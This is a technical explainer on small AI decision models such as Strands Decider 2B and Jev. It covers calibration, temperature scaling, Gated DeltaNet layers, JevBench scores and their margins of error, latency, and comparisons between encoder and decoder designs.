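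The same formula explains why this kind of training can produce calibrated probabilities. Suppose 66.5% of tickets like this one belong in billing. The average push on the billing score is then 0.665 − 0.665 = 0, so the score stays the same. If the share were 80%, the pushes would raise the score until the probability reached 0.8.

A developer could also use the Brier score as the loss, since the true probabilities minimise it too. The two losses differ in how they treat confident errors. If the probability a model gives the right option falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, cross-entropy rises from 4.6 to 9.2, while the Brier score barely changes because it is already close to its maximum of 2. Cross-entropy therefore penalises extreme mistakes more heavily, but it is also more sensitive to wrong labels in the data, because a mislabelled example looks like an extreme mistake.

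A model that is well calibrated on its training data may be poorly calibrated on other data. If it goes through the same examples many times, it can memorize their answers and become too confident about new ones. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which is applied after training and divides every score by one number, the temperature, before softmax.

| Temperature | Billing | Subscriptions | Fraud |
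|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Billing stays first at every temperature, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on examples they kept out of training. Because they choose only one number, a few hundred examples can be enough. A company that uses Strands Decider can do this with its own tickets, without changing the model's weights. It needs only the probabilities, which it raises to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and then divides by their new total.

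However, a single temperature can't fix every error. If the model is overconfident about fraud and underconfident about billing, adjusting the temperature to correct one will make the other worse.

### Training data and versions

Brooker's results for v19 on nine question sets, some public and some generated, give an idea of what the project trained the model to do.

| Test set | What it contains | v19's score |
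|---|---|---|
| Held-out short tasks | brief decisions of kinds not used in training | 0.647 |
| MuSiQue | questions that need facts from several passages | 0.882 |
| ContractNLI | whether a confidentiality agreement supports a statement | 0.873 |
| BoardgameQA | reasoning with rules that conflict | 0.820 |
| HotpotQA (held out) | questions that combine facts from encyclopedia articles | 0.719 |
| Generated, from v16 | artificial examples | 0.857 |
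| Generated, from v18 | artificial examples | 0.777 |
| Adequacy, HelpSteer2 | AI replies that people have rated | 0.722 |
| Adequacy, generated | artificial examples, balanced | 0.788 |

Answering questions from ContractNLI and BoardgameQA is harder than sorting short messages. A ContractNLI question might ask whether an agreement lets the recipient of confidential information share it with employees, and the answer may depend on an exception several pages after the main rule. In BoardgameQA, two rules can lead to opposite conclusions, and the text states which one takes priority. A support policy with a general refund rule and an exception for annual plans has the same structure.

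Brooker labels HotpotQA as held out, meaning that v19 did not train on it. MuSiQue, ContractNLI and BoardgameQA have no such label, so v19 probably trained on other examples from those collections. The two lowest scores in the table are both for held-out material. Questions in both HotpotQA and MuSiQue require facts from several passages, and MuSiQue's creators designed it to be the harder of the two, yet v19 scored 0.882 on MuSiQue and only 0.719 on HotpotQA. The wording and the number of options may account for some of this gap, but it is consistent with v19 doing better on the kinds of question it trained on. A company's own tickets will resemble the held-out sets more than the sets v19 probably trained on.

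Public datasets rarely look like the requests that an agent makes, and generated examples can fill that gap. Typically, a larger language model writes a situation, a question, some options and the right answer. This is cheap and can cover cases for which no public data exists. But the small model also learns the larger one's mistakes, and its probabilities then match the larger model's answers instead of the correct ones.

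The test in the last row is balanced and has two possible answers, so a model that always answered "adequate" would score 0.50, and v19's 0.788 is a real improvement on guessing. In an unbalanced test where 80% of the replies were adequate, a model that always answered "adequate" would score 0.80.

Judging by the names of the generated sets, versions 16 and 18 each came with a new batch of artificial examples. Brooker kept both batches as tests for later designs. Version 19 scores eight points lower on the newer batch than on the older one, so the newer batch seems harder.

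Brooker found that v19's results vary between runs by enough that chance could account for another design's small lead on JevBench. Such variation also inflates the best score when a developer tries many versions. If nineteen versions were equally good and chance shifted each score with a standard deviation of two points, the best would on average score almost four points above the typical one. A developer can check whether an improvement is real by training the same version several times, or by testing the winner on questions that were not used to choose it.

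### What such a model costs to train

In the interview that Сизов reports, Brooker did not expect the big AI companies to dominate decision models, because making something interesting at the small end of the market costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. His estimate covers small decision models in general. A single training run can probably cost much less, since Unsloth trained Qwen3.5-2B in 40 minutes. The rest of the budget would go on failed versions, using a larger model to generate examples, and tests. The estimate leaves out the engineer's time, which costs more than any of these, and what Alibaba spent on the base model.

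TypeSafe's chief executive, Almeida, told TechCrunch that people saw a gold rush but might be underestimating how hard it is to build truly intelligent models, and that TypeSafe had no real competition so far. Сизов counts dozens of similar models since Jev's launch. That supports Brooker's view that entry is cheap, but it doesn't answer Almeida's objection, because it doesn't show that the models are good. AWS itself soon used far more data, and Faisal reports 17.48 million training examples for the second version of Strands Decider.

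### Why most layers use Gated DeltaNet

An ordinary attention layer compares each token with every token before it. An input of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons, and one of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million, a hundred times as many. This can become a problem for a decision model, because the state might be a whole contract or the full record of an agent's actions.

Only six of Qwen3.5-2B's 24 layers work this way. The other 18 use Gated DeltaNet, a method from 2024 that replaces the comparisons with a fixed-size memory. Each of these layers updates its memory once per token, so ten times as many tokens take ten times as much work. The layers come in groups of four, with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Strands Decider inherited this arrangement from Qwen.

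The memory is a matrix S that links keys to values. Each token produces a key k, which works like an address, and a value v, the information to store there. The layer then updates the memory:

S_new = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

The gate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old memory survives. The product αSk is what the memory currently returns for this key, so the bracket is the difference between the new value and the stored one. That difference is the "delta" in the name, and the number β determines how much of it the layer writes.

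Suppose that α and β are both 1 and that the key has length 1. Looking up the same key after the update gives

S_new k = Sk + (v − Sk) = v

The new value has replaced the old one exactly. If a ticket first lists the customer on the basic plan and later records that they upgraded last week, such a layer can overwrite the first fact. A simpler memory that only adds new values would return a mixture of the two.

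According to Qwen, each of these layers has 16 such memories, each with 128 rows and 128 columns. Over eighteen layers this comes to 4.7 million numbers, or about 9 megabytes at two bytes each, whether the state is a sentence or a long contract. A memory of fixed size can't keep every detail of a long text. But the six attention layers keep keys and values for every token, which makes it easier to retrieve an exact invoice number or date.

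Those six layers still make the total computation grow faster than the length of the input, but attention in all 24 layers would require four times as many comparisons. Gated DeltaNet also has more fixed overhead, so it saves time only on longer inputs. Brooker saw this when he compared v19 with a design that used attention throughout, which was faster on short prompts but slowed down more as they grew. Gated DeltaNet may therefore offer no advantage to a company that sorts two-line messages.

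### One state, several questions

A program that asks several questions about one ticket can run the ticket through the network once, store the results and reuse them for every question. This works because, in a causal model, the results for the ticket don't depend on the question that follows. Brooker notes that language models already do this with a KV (key-value) cache and a prefix cache.

Suppose the state is an email thread of 2,000 tokens, and each of three questions takes 60 tokens with its options. Reprocessing the thread for each question means running 6,180 tokens through the network. Storing the state reduces this to 2,180, about a third as many.

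An attention layer keeps a separate record for each token, so the software can discard the records for one question and start the next from the end of the state. A Gated DeltaNet layer overwrites its memory as it processes tokens, so the software has to save a copy of that memory at the end of the state and restore it for each question. Otherwise, traces of the first question would affect the answer to the second. When options need separate scores, the software can start each one from a saved copy in the same way.

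A stored state is valid only up to the first token that changes. An agent's record usually grows at the end, so the earlier part can be reused at the next step. But if a developer puts the current time in the first line, the software has to reprocess the whole state for every request. Moving the time to the end solves this.

Reuse also has a disadvantage, because the network processes the state before the question and so can't focus on the parts of the state that are relevant to the question. The question's tokens can still draw on the stored records in the attention layers, but the state's vectors are the same whether the question is about money or tone.

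### What tuning can wear away

Brooker told TechCrunch that developers have to be careful to improve the model's accuracy and calibration on decisions without damaging its ability to handle different languages or the knowledge that makes it versatile.

The risk arises because the model uses the same weights for everything. Qwen says that Qwen3.5-2B supports 201 languages and dialects. If nearly all the training examples for decisions are in English, the loss barely measures performance in Korean, so training will keep a change that helps with English tickets even if it makes the results on Korean ones worse. Training can damage the model's knowledge of facts in the same way. To send "my bank has started a chargeback" to the right queue, the model needs to know that a chargeback is a bank's reversal of a card payment, which the queue's description may not mention.

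LoRA limits the damage but does not rule it out. The original weights remain on disk, and a developer who kept the correction separate can remove it to restore the old model. But while the correction is in place, it affects every input, including the Korean ones.

Test scores can hide such losses because they cover only what is in the test. In Unsloth's results, Qwen3.5-2B was five points ahead of the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B on the main set of decisions after training, but 16 points behind on BANKING77 and 14 behind on CLINC150, a similar test with 150 categories. Someone who relied on the first result alone would have picked the worse model for sorting bank messages.

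A company that retrains Strands Decider on its own tickets takes on the same risk. It can check for damage by translating a few hundred tickets into the other languages its customers use and comparing the model's accuracy on them before and after retraining. If accuracy falls, it can add training examples in those languages or stop training earlier.

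## How well it scores: JevBench and measured speed

Benchmark Heaven, a website that compares AI models on ability and price, built JevBench to rank decision models and runs the tests itself. Its *Jev-class decision models* (2026) gives the results of version 1.2, which covers 21 systems and 534 decisions. The site scored the systems on 20 September, five days after TypeSafe released Jev.

Each task gives the system a state and a question with a limited set of answers, much like the double-charge ticket. The average task has about 950 input tokens, so many states are far longer than a customer's two-line message. The tasks fall into four tiers. One of them, "judge", includes yes-or-no questions that ask the system to assess an answer. The "intelligence" score is a weighted average of accuracy on the four tiers, and Jev's works out like this:

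| Tier | Decisions | Weight | Jev's accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 | 14% | 100.0% | 14.0 |
| Standard | 96 | 28% | 99.0% | 27.7 |
| Judge | 146 | 28% | 94.5% | 26.5 |
| Hard | 220 | 30% | 74.1% | 22.2 |
| **Intelligence** | **534** | | | **90.4** |

Jev got all but one of the easy and standard decisions right, so those tiers, which carry 42% of the weight, can hardly distinguish it from a better model. The hard tier distinguishes models best, but each hard decision counts for only 0.14 points, compared with 0.29 for each standard decision.

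### One score from four

Benchmark Heaven combines intelligence with scores for calibration, speed and cost, each out of 100. It multiplies the four and takes the fourth root, which is called the geometric mean:

JevBench Score = (intelligence × calibration × speed × cost)^(1/4)

Jev's scores are 90, 83, 83 and 52, and their geometric mean is 75.35. The site's figure of 75.4 is calculated from the unrounded scores. Six of the 17 ranked systems are listed below. SemIf and djev are imitations of Jev, and the last three are general language models.

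| Rank | System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Price per 1,000 decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jev 1.13 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | $0.040 | 75.4 |
| 2 | SemIf | 86 | 73 | 84 | 59 | about $0.022 | 74.7 |
| 3 | djev | 88 | 65 | 91 | 58 | $0.026 | 74.3 |
| 11 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | $0.242 | 66.2 |
| 14 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 68 | 82 | 27 | $0.264 | 60.9 |
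| 15 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | $0.594 | 57.8 |

OpenAI's Luna has the highest intelligence score and better calibration than Jev, but it comes eleventh because of its price. The official formula uses a geometric mean, which one low score lowers more than it would an ordinary average. With an ordinary average, Luna would score 73 and come fourth, still behind Jev at 77. Luna would need a cost score of about 48 to match Jev under the official formula.

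The published figures fit a rule for scoring cost. A price of 0.1 cents per thousand decisions scores 100, and every tenfold increase takes off 30 points, so doubling the price lowers the score by about nine. By that rule, Luna would match Jev at about 5.5 cents per thousand decisions, less than a quarter of Luna's actual price.

Sorting 10,000 tickets costs $2.42 with Luna and $0.40 with Jev. If the six-point difference in intelligence carried over to those tickets, Luna would sort about 600 more of them correctly for an extra two dollars, which most companies would pay. Price matters much more for a program that makes millions of decisions a day, so the formula's heavy weight on cost makes sense there.

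Almeida claims that general language models tend to be overconfident. Gemini's calibration score of 68 fits that claim, but Luna and DeepSeek are both better calibrated than Jev in this test. Jev's advantages over those two are its lower price and, by a smaller margin, its speed.

### Estimated prices

Many of the prices in the ranking are estimates. For a model that people run on their own machines, Benchmark Heaven estimates what a large hosting company would charge. Jev, Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek have real price lists. For djev, the ranking uses a price that its maker, Maisa, had announced but not yet begun to charge.

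The order at the top can depend on these estimates. SemIf is 0.7 points behind Jev and, by the cost rule above, would take first place if its true price were about a sixth lower than the estimate. If its true price were twice the estimate, its score would drop to about 72, behind djev.

The service classifier.dev shows how much price alone can change a score. Its fast tier runs on Jev, so Benchmark Heaven lists it without a rank. It scored 84.8, more than nine points above Jev, although both have an intelligence score of 90. Most of the difference comes from price, which Benchmark Heaven calculated from a $20 monthly plan that allows 200,000 classifications a day. A customer who uses the full allowance pays a third of a cent per thousand classifications. At 2,000 a day, the same plan costs 33 cents per thousand, which would lower the score to about 62.

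Strands Decider 2B is free to download, so its cost score would also rest on an estimate. If the site priced it at half of SemIf's figure, because SemIf's base model has twice as many parameters, and gave it SemIf's speed score, it could match Jev's 75.4 with an intelligence score of 80 and a calibration score of 70. A small model can rank high on JevBench while making about twice as many mistakes as Jev, so the intelligence column is the first one to look at.

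### Where Strands Decider 2B stands

AWS released Strands Decider 2B eleven days after Benchmark Heaven scored version 1.2, so the model is not in that version's table. Neither is Brooker's prototype, which briefly led its size class. That lead means less if the class was small, and none of the 21 systems in the September table has "2B" in its name, although some names give no size.

Brooker reports that v19, the final design, scored 168 on JevBench and 162 on a second test set called JF100. These appear to be counts of correct answers, and the JevBench count can't be compared with the site's scores without the total number of questions. If v19 answered all 534 JevBench decisions, its accuracy would be 31%. That seems unlikely because the model scored between 65% and 88% on the project's own test sets, so Brooker probably used only part of the benchmark. If that part was the hard tier, v19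 got 168 of 220 right, or 76%, which is slightly better than Jev.

To assess calibration, Brooker compares the Brier scores of several designs. One with about eight billion parameters beat the two-billion-parameter v19 on both test sets, so there is room to improve on a model of v19's size. But the comparison covers only designs from one project, so it doesn't show whether v19's probabilities are more or less trustworthy than Jev's.

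JF100 is useful mainly as a check on JevBench. Benchmark Heaven publishes its test software, scoring rules and public tasks, which lets outsiders repeat the tests but also lets developers train on the tasks, or try many versions of a model and keep the one that happens to score best. If a new version scores higher on JevBench but not on JF100, the developer has reason to suspect that it has merely adapted to JevBench's questions. The check is weaker if the developer also uses JF100 to choose between versions.

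v19 got 162 answers right, so the set must have at least 162 questions, although its name suggests a hundred items. Perhaps it has a hundred situations with several questions each. Brooker notes that the inputs in both sets tend to be short. Good results therefore provide little evidence about decisions that depend on a long contract or an agent's full record.

By November AWS was quoting other benchmarks. Faisal reports AWS's results for the largest model in each of the first two versions of Strands Decider.

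| Benchmark | Largest first-version model | Largest second-version model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Index | 48.8 | 71.5 | 22.7 |
| DecisionPivot | 23.2 | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Average of six public text benchmarks | 70.0 | 82.1 | 12.1 |

The first-version model compared here is the one 杨 calls 26B-A4B, not the 2B. Such a name usually means 26 billion parameters in total, with about 4 billion active for each token. Faisal, who warns that the comparison is not like for like, describes all 26 billion as active. If the name is accurate and the new 31-billion-parameter model uses all its parameters for every token, the new model does nearly eight times as much calculation per token as the old one. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the benchmark, with the two models 12 points apart on one measure and 61 on another.

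Hugging Face's Decision Index already lists more than 300 model entries, so a buyer can compare far more systems there than JevBench covered in September.

### How precise the scores are

Any test uses a sample of the questions it could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different result. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, a rough 95% confidence interval is

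p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Jev got 163 of the 220 hard decisions right, or 74.1%. The formula gives a margin of 5.8 percentage points, so Jev's accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 80%. For a model with an accuracy of about 75%, the margin shrinks slowly as the test grows:

| Questions | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.5 |
| 220 | ±5.7 |
| 534 | ±3.7 |
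| 2,000 | ±1.9 |

Jev's overall intelligence score is more precise than its score on the hard tier, because Jev makes so few mistakes on the other tiers. Applying the formula to each tier and combining the results by weight gives 90.4 ± 2.1. A change of 2.1 points in intelligence moves the JevBench Score by about 0.4. SemIf's score has a similar margin of error, and both systems' calibration scores are also uncertain, so Jev's lead of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance.

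Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same questions, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose a company tries two models on 220 tickets, and on 40 of them exactly one model is right. If the models were equally good, each of those 40 tickets would be like a coin toss, and the lead would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 tickets. A lead of four tickets could easily be due to chance, but a lead of 14 would be good evidence that one model is better on tickets of this kind.

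The margins cover only sampling error, not errors caused by the way a test presents its questions, which can be much larger. Benchmark Heaven found an extreme case in open-alternative-jev, an imitation of Jev built on Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model from the same family as Strands Decider's base model. On yes-or-no questions in the judge tier, open-alternative-jev scored 72% when "yes" was listed first and 21% when "no" was listed first.

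A model that ignored the text would get two accuracies that add up to 100%. For instance, if it always chose the first option, it would be right on every "yes" question in one order and every "no" question in the other. The two results here add up to 93%, so this system, averaged over both orders, judged answers no better than a model that never read them. It still ranks fifth on JevBench. Strands Decider 2B should be less affected by option order if it scores each option separately, as it seems to. A developer can check by sending a few hundred requests twice, with the options reversed the second time.

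JevBench also depends on a single operator, who wrote the tasks, set the weights and ran the tests from one server. A second benchmark comes from Arize AI, which sells software for monitoring and testing AI systems. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) compares eight decision models, including Jev, on detecting made-up statements in a model's output, grading answers, and routing requests within an agent. Besides accuracy, latency and cost, it measures how much results change with the wording of the prompt, which JevBench does not score separately.

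Bennett compares the models in a knockout bracket, which is good for picking a winner but poor for ranking the rest. With eight models drawn at random, the second-best has a three-in-seven chance of landing in the same half as the best and being eliminated before the final.

### Measured speed

Brooker measured a median latency of about 65 milliseconds for v19. At that speed, an agent that makes forty small choices in a row would spend about 2.6 seconds on them. Jev's median in Benchmark Heaven's test was 650 milliseconds, or 26 seconds for the same forty choices. The two measurements cover different things, so they don't show that Strands Decider is ten times as fast.

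Benchmark Heaven sent its requests from a server in Germany to TypeSafe's public service, whose servers are near the American West Coast, some 9,000 kilometres away. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip takes at least 90 milliseconds, and opening a new connection requires further round trips. Strands Decider has the advantage of avoiding this delay when it runs on the developer's own machine, but that is due to its location, not its efficiency.

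Hardware and model size affect speed as much as distance does. InsiderLLM's *Jev Mode on a 3090* describes a test of Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with 27 billion parameters, on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card from 2020. The model took 26 milliseconds to write each token. Choosing from a list was 1.3 times as fast as writing a four-token answer and 5.5 times as fast as writing a 50-token one.

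We can estimate from those figures how long one choice took. If a choice takes T milliseconds, nearly all of it spent reading the prompt, then writing an answer of n tokens takes about T + 26n milliseconds. With fifty tokens, (T + 1,300) / T = 5.5, so T is about 290 milliseconds. The four-token result gives about 350 milliseconds, and rounding in the 1.3 ratio can explain the difference. A choice therefore took about 0.3 seconds, and a much smaller model or a much shorter prompt would eliminate most of that time.

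| Model | Time per decision | Where the model ran | Network delay included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Decider v19 | 65 ms | Brooker's test set-up | not stated |
| Qwen3.6-27B | about 300 ms | one RTX 3090 | no |
| Jev, tested by Jevals | 440–480 ms | TypeSafe's servers | yes |
| Jev, tested by Benchmark Heaven | 650 ms | TypeSafe's servers | yes, from Germany |

Brooker's post gives no processor or input length for the 65-millisecond figure, so a developer with a laptop can't count on reproducing it. The time also grows with the length of the state. Even on identical hardware, two testers could get different figures if one stored the state and reused it for several questions.

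Benchmark Heaven tries to make its comparison fairer by adjusting the measured times. It doubles the latency of models that run on private or demonstration servers, to imitate a service with many customers, and adds 0.15 seconds for those on its own machines. It describes this adjustment as an assumption and publishes the raw times as well. For a model as fast as v19, the adjustment would add more than the measured time itself. If the doubling comes first, 65 milliseconds becomes 280.

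A median also doesn't show how long the slowest requests take. In Benchmark Heaven's test, 95% of Jev's answers arrived within 720 milliseconds, only slightly above the median. But if slow requests occur independently, an agent that makes forty requests in a row has an 87% chance that at least one will be among the slowest 5%. A developer who sets a time limit for each decision should measure the slow requests as well, using inputs of realistic length on the machine that will run the model.

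## What changes with a different base model

Strands Decider 2B gets most of its abilities from Qwen3.5-2B, so keeping the recipe and changing the base might produce a better decision model. On 4 October 2026, three days after the release, Brooker published a comparison of the finished model with four designs built on Google models that process at least part of the text in both directions. AWS then moved to Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, and had released nine decision models built on it by 23 November.

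### Decoders and encoders

Qwen3.5-2B is a decoder, like the networks behind nearly all chatbots, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Its training requires this restriction, because a network with access to the next token would learn nothing from predicting it. An encoder, such as BERT, computes each token's vector from the text on both sides. Google trained BERT, the 2018 model that developers turned into classifiers, by hiding about 15% of the tokens in a text and having the network predict them.

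Suppose a customer writes, "I was charged twice. Please don't refund it, the second payment was for my sister's plan." In a decoder, the vectors for "charged twice" are the same as if the message had continued as an angry complaint, because the explanation comes later. In an encoder, those vectors can reflect the sister's plan. A decoder can still use the explanation, because Strands Decider scores the vectors at the end of the input, which can draw on both sentences. But a decoder can combine the two sentences only in the later tokens, while an encoder can use both to revise every vector in every layer.

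After the launch, a couple of people asked Brooker why Strands Decider was a modified language model rather than an encoder. Developers widely use encoders for classification, and a decision model is a classifier whose categories change with each request. Brooker called the question fair and admitted that the project was, in a sense, "abusing a decoder as an encoder".

Decoders also have a practical advantage. AI companies spend far more on training them because chatbots are built on them, so a developer looking for a small open model will find more recent decoders than encoders. A well-trained decoder could beat an older encoder even if reading in both directions is better in itself.

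### The five designs

| Design | Base model | Type | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| v19 | Qwen3.5-2B | decoder | about 2 billion |
| b1 | T5Gemma 2 | encoder and decoder | 1 billion + 1 billion |
| b2 | T5Gemma 2 | encoder and decoder | 4 billion + 4 billion |
| e1a | encoder half of T5Gemma | encoder | 2.6 billion |
| e1b | encoder half of T5Gemma | encoder with restricted attention | 2.6 billion |

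The final design of Strands Decider 2B is v19. T5Gemma and T5Gemma 2 are Google models with an encoder, which processes the input in both directions, and a decoder, which then works forwards through its own tokens using the encoder's results. In translation, the classic use of this design, the encoder processes a whole German sentence before the decoder writes the English one. Brooker replaced the layer that predicts words with the project's pointer head for b1 and b2, and kept only the encoder for e1a.

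In e1a, every token can draw on every other token, so the vectors for a ticket depend on the question asked about it. A program with three questions about one ticket has to run the ticket through the network three times. Brooker designed e1b to avoid this. The ticket's tokens can draw on the whole ticket but not on any question, and each question's tokens can draw only on the ticket and that question. The program can then run all three questions together without them affecting one another, and software can store the ticket's results for later questions, as it does with a decoder.

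Brooker also measured two other encoders, ModernBERT and ettin-encoder-1b, with their weights frozen. Both did worse than T5Gemma for their size, so Brooker didn't train them. This narrowed the field with little computation, but results before training can be a poor guide to results afterwards. Training took Unsloth's Qwen model from 1% to 58% on bank customers' messages. ModernBERT and Ettin were built as encoders, whereas Google made T5Gemma by converting Gemma 2, a decoder from 2024. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about models built as encoders.

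### Accuracy and calibration

The best results came from b2. It beat v19 on JevBench in both accuracy and Brier score. On JF100, the project's other outside test, it matched v19's accuracy and had a better Brier score. But b2 has about four times as many parameters as v19, and Brooker warns that the comparison is not like for like. The extra parameters could account for the whole improvement.

The encoder e1b is much closer to v19 in size. It got slightly more JevBench questions right, but by less than the variation between training runs of v19, and its calibration was slightly worse. On JF100, its calibration matched v19's, but it got slightly fewer questions right. The two models roughly tied, even though e1b has about a third more parameters. If reading in both directions were a large advantage for such decisions, e1b should have done clearly better, unless the age of its base model cancelled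 the benefit.

### Speed on short and long inputs

The two encoders had a median latency of around 35 milliseconds, compared with 65 for v19. An agent that makes forty small choices in a row would spend 1.4 seconds on them instead of 2.6. The encoder-decoder designs were the slowest.

The encoders were larger than v19 but ran faster on inputs of this length. Brooker attributes the speed difference to the higher fixed overhead of Gated DeltaNet, which v19 uses in 18 of its 24 layers.

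As prompts grew, e1b's time rose faster than v19's because all 26 of e1b's layers use full attention. An encoder compares each token with every token in the text, so 1,000 tokens need about a million comparisons per layer, or 26 million in all. For the same input, v19 needs about half a million comparisons in each of six layers, or 3 million in all. At 10,000 tokens, the totals are 2.6 billion for e1b and 300 million for v19. On a long enough input, this difference outweighs the fixed overhead of Gated DeltaNet, and v19 becomes faster. JevBench and JF100 favour e1b because their inputs are mostly short. A company that checks long contracts can't expect to halve its latency by switching to an encoder.

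Encoders have another disadvantage in agents, whose records grow with every step. A decoder can reuse its stored results for the earlier part of the record, but in an encoder a new entry changes every vector before it. Suppose an agent's record has 2,000 tokens at the first decision and grows by 200 tokens before each of the next nine. Over the ten decisions, v19 processes 3,800 tokens of record with stored results, while e1b processes 29,000 because it has to process the whole record each time. e1b's stored results help only when a program asks several questions about an unchanged state.

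### Better on the project's tests, worse on JevBench

Brooker also ran e1a, the encoder without restrictions, on the nine evaluation sets the project had used for v19. It won on seven and was very slightly behind on the other two, with an average lead of three percentage points. It lost on JevBench and JF100.

| Test | v19 | e1a |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.882 | 0.948 |
| BoardgameQA | 0.820 | 0.884 |
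| Held-out short tasks | 0.647 | 0.695 |
| HotpotQA (held out) | 0.719 | 0.748 |
| ContractNLI | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| JevBench, correct answers | 168 | 153 |
| JF100, correct answers | 162 | 158 |

On MuSiQue, e1a made fewer than half as many errors as v19. It makes sense that an encoder would do well on questions that combine several passages, because a fact in the last passage can change how the network represents the first.

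Brooker tentatively attributes the JevBench result to the encoder generalising worse, meaning that it loses more accuracy on questions unlike those it trained on. Brooker also wonders whether letting the question influence how the model reads the state is a weakness. For example, e1a might learn to pick out details of the state that matter for the kinds of question in its training data, then pick out the wrong ones when a question is unfamiliar. The vectors e1b produces for the state can't depend on the question, so they have to be useful for any question.

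The held-out results are evidence against a broad version of this explanation, since e1a beat v19 on the short tasks and HotpotQA, both of which the project had kept out of training. It is still possible that e1a handles new subjects well but new forms of request badly. The project probably formatted its held-out questions like its training data, while an outsider wrote JevBench.

The result for e1b supports Brooker's suspicion about the question's influence. Both encoders have the same base model, but on JevBench e1b did about as well as v19 while e1a fell 15 answers short, so the base model's age can't explain the shortfall by itself. Brooker deliberately changed which tokens could draw on which between the two. However, both encoders were slightly behind v19 on JF100, so the evidence comes from a single benchmark.

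Chance may also have contributed. A gap of 15 answers is statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if there were at most 58 questions that only one of the two models got right. Two models this different could easily exceed that number, and the test doesn't account for variation between training runs. The four-answer gap on JF100 is too small to mean much. v19's score may also be inflated, because Brooker chose it from a long series of versions, possibly using JevBench scores, while the encoders were early attempts.

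Brooker calls the experiment "hopelessly confounded", meaning that several things changed at once and nobody can tell which of them caused a difference. The designs differ in architecture and base model, and only some of the base models had instruction tuning, which is further training in following requests. The Ettin models could provide a cleaner test. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University trained them in pairs, each with an encoder and a decoder of the same size trained on the same data. A developer could attach the pointer head to both models in a pair, train them identically and see how much the direction of reading matters.

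### Four Gemma 4 models, then five

AWS has released two sets of decision models built on Gemma 4, so some accounts give four models and others five. The Strands Agents blog announced the set of four between the launch of Strands Decider 2B on 1 October and Strands Agents' 9 November post, *Amazon saves millions by replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Strands Decider* (2026). AWS released the set of five, Strands Decider v2, on 23 November.

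| Release | Date in 2026 | Base model | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Decider 2B | 1 October | Qwen3.5-2B | 1 |
| First Gemma 4 set | between 1 October and 9 November | Gemma 4 | 4 |
| Strands Decider v2 | 23 November | Gemma 4 | 5 |

"v2" refers to the public release and is unrelated to Brooker's numbering, in which Strands Decider 2B is v19. "v1" now refers to the earlier generation, which covers both the first Gemma 4 set and the Qwen model. The dates also show that Amazon's ticketing result predates v2, although Faisal reports it in an article about the v2 release.

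Google DeepMind offers Gemma 4 in five sizes: E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B A4B and 31B. The largest version 1 model was the 26B A4B, so none of the four version 1 models used the 31B. If each used a different size, they must have used the other four. Version 2 then covers all five.

### What the sizes mean

The "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective". These models keep many of their parameters in lookup tables, which take up storage but need very little calculation, so their files are larger than their names suggest. Strands Decider 2B is a different model from E2B, despite the similar name.

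The 26B-A4B is a mixture of experts. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture of experts has many smaller networks in each layer, and a router selects a few of them for each token. This model stores about 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Memory for weights at two bytes each | Rough time per decision |
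|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | about 2 billion | about 10 GB | 20 ms |
| E4B | about 4 billion | about 16 GB | 45 ms |
| 12B | 12 billion | 24 GB | 130 ms |
| 26B-A4B | about 4 billion | 52 GB | 45 ms |
| 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 340 ms |

The times in the last column are estimates based on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which took about 0.3 seconds for one choice on a gaming graphics card. They assume that time is proportional to the parameters used per token. Real times will depend on the hardware and the length of the state, and fixed overheads will make the smaller models slower than estimated. The two largest models wouldn't fit on that card without compression.

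The table shows what hardware each model suits. The 26B-A4B needs about as much computation as the E4B but a little over three times the memory. That makes it attractive for a server that has plenty of memory and handles many requests, but unsuitable for most laptops. Faisal reports that the E2B version of v2 can run on an ordinary processor.

Strands Agents presents the first set as a way for developers to compare model sizes for routing, guardrails (checks that block unwanted actions), evaluation and other agent decisions. A developer can test every model that fits on the available hardware with the same few hundred tickets, then choose the smallest one whose accuracy and calibration are good enough. The larger model won't always do better. When Unsloth trained two Qwen models, the larger one was better at general decisions but much worse at sorting bank messages.

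### What else comes with Gemma 4

A new base model also changes which inputs and languages a decision model can handle. According to Google DeepMind, all Gemma 4 models accept text and images, three of the five sizes accept audio, and the family can handle inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. 杨 reports that v2 improved markedly on image and video tasks. A shop could therefore include a photograph of a broken item in the state, rather than describe the damage in words as it would for a text-only model. Even if the base model supports audio, the decision model may not accept recordings, because AWS would also have to support them in its software and training.

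Google DeepMind says Gemma 4 covers more than 140 languages, while Qwen lists 201 languages and dialects for Qwen3.5-2B. These counts don't measure how well each model handles a particular language. Public rankings help little here because the Decision Index and JevBench both use English data, according to PyTorchKR's *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Of the 70 models then in the Decision Index, only two listed Korean on their model cards.

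Google DeepMind releases Gemma 4 under the Apache License 2.0, which AWS also uses for v2. A company that sells a product containing a v2 model therefore doesn't have to reconcile two sets of terms.

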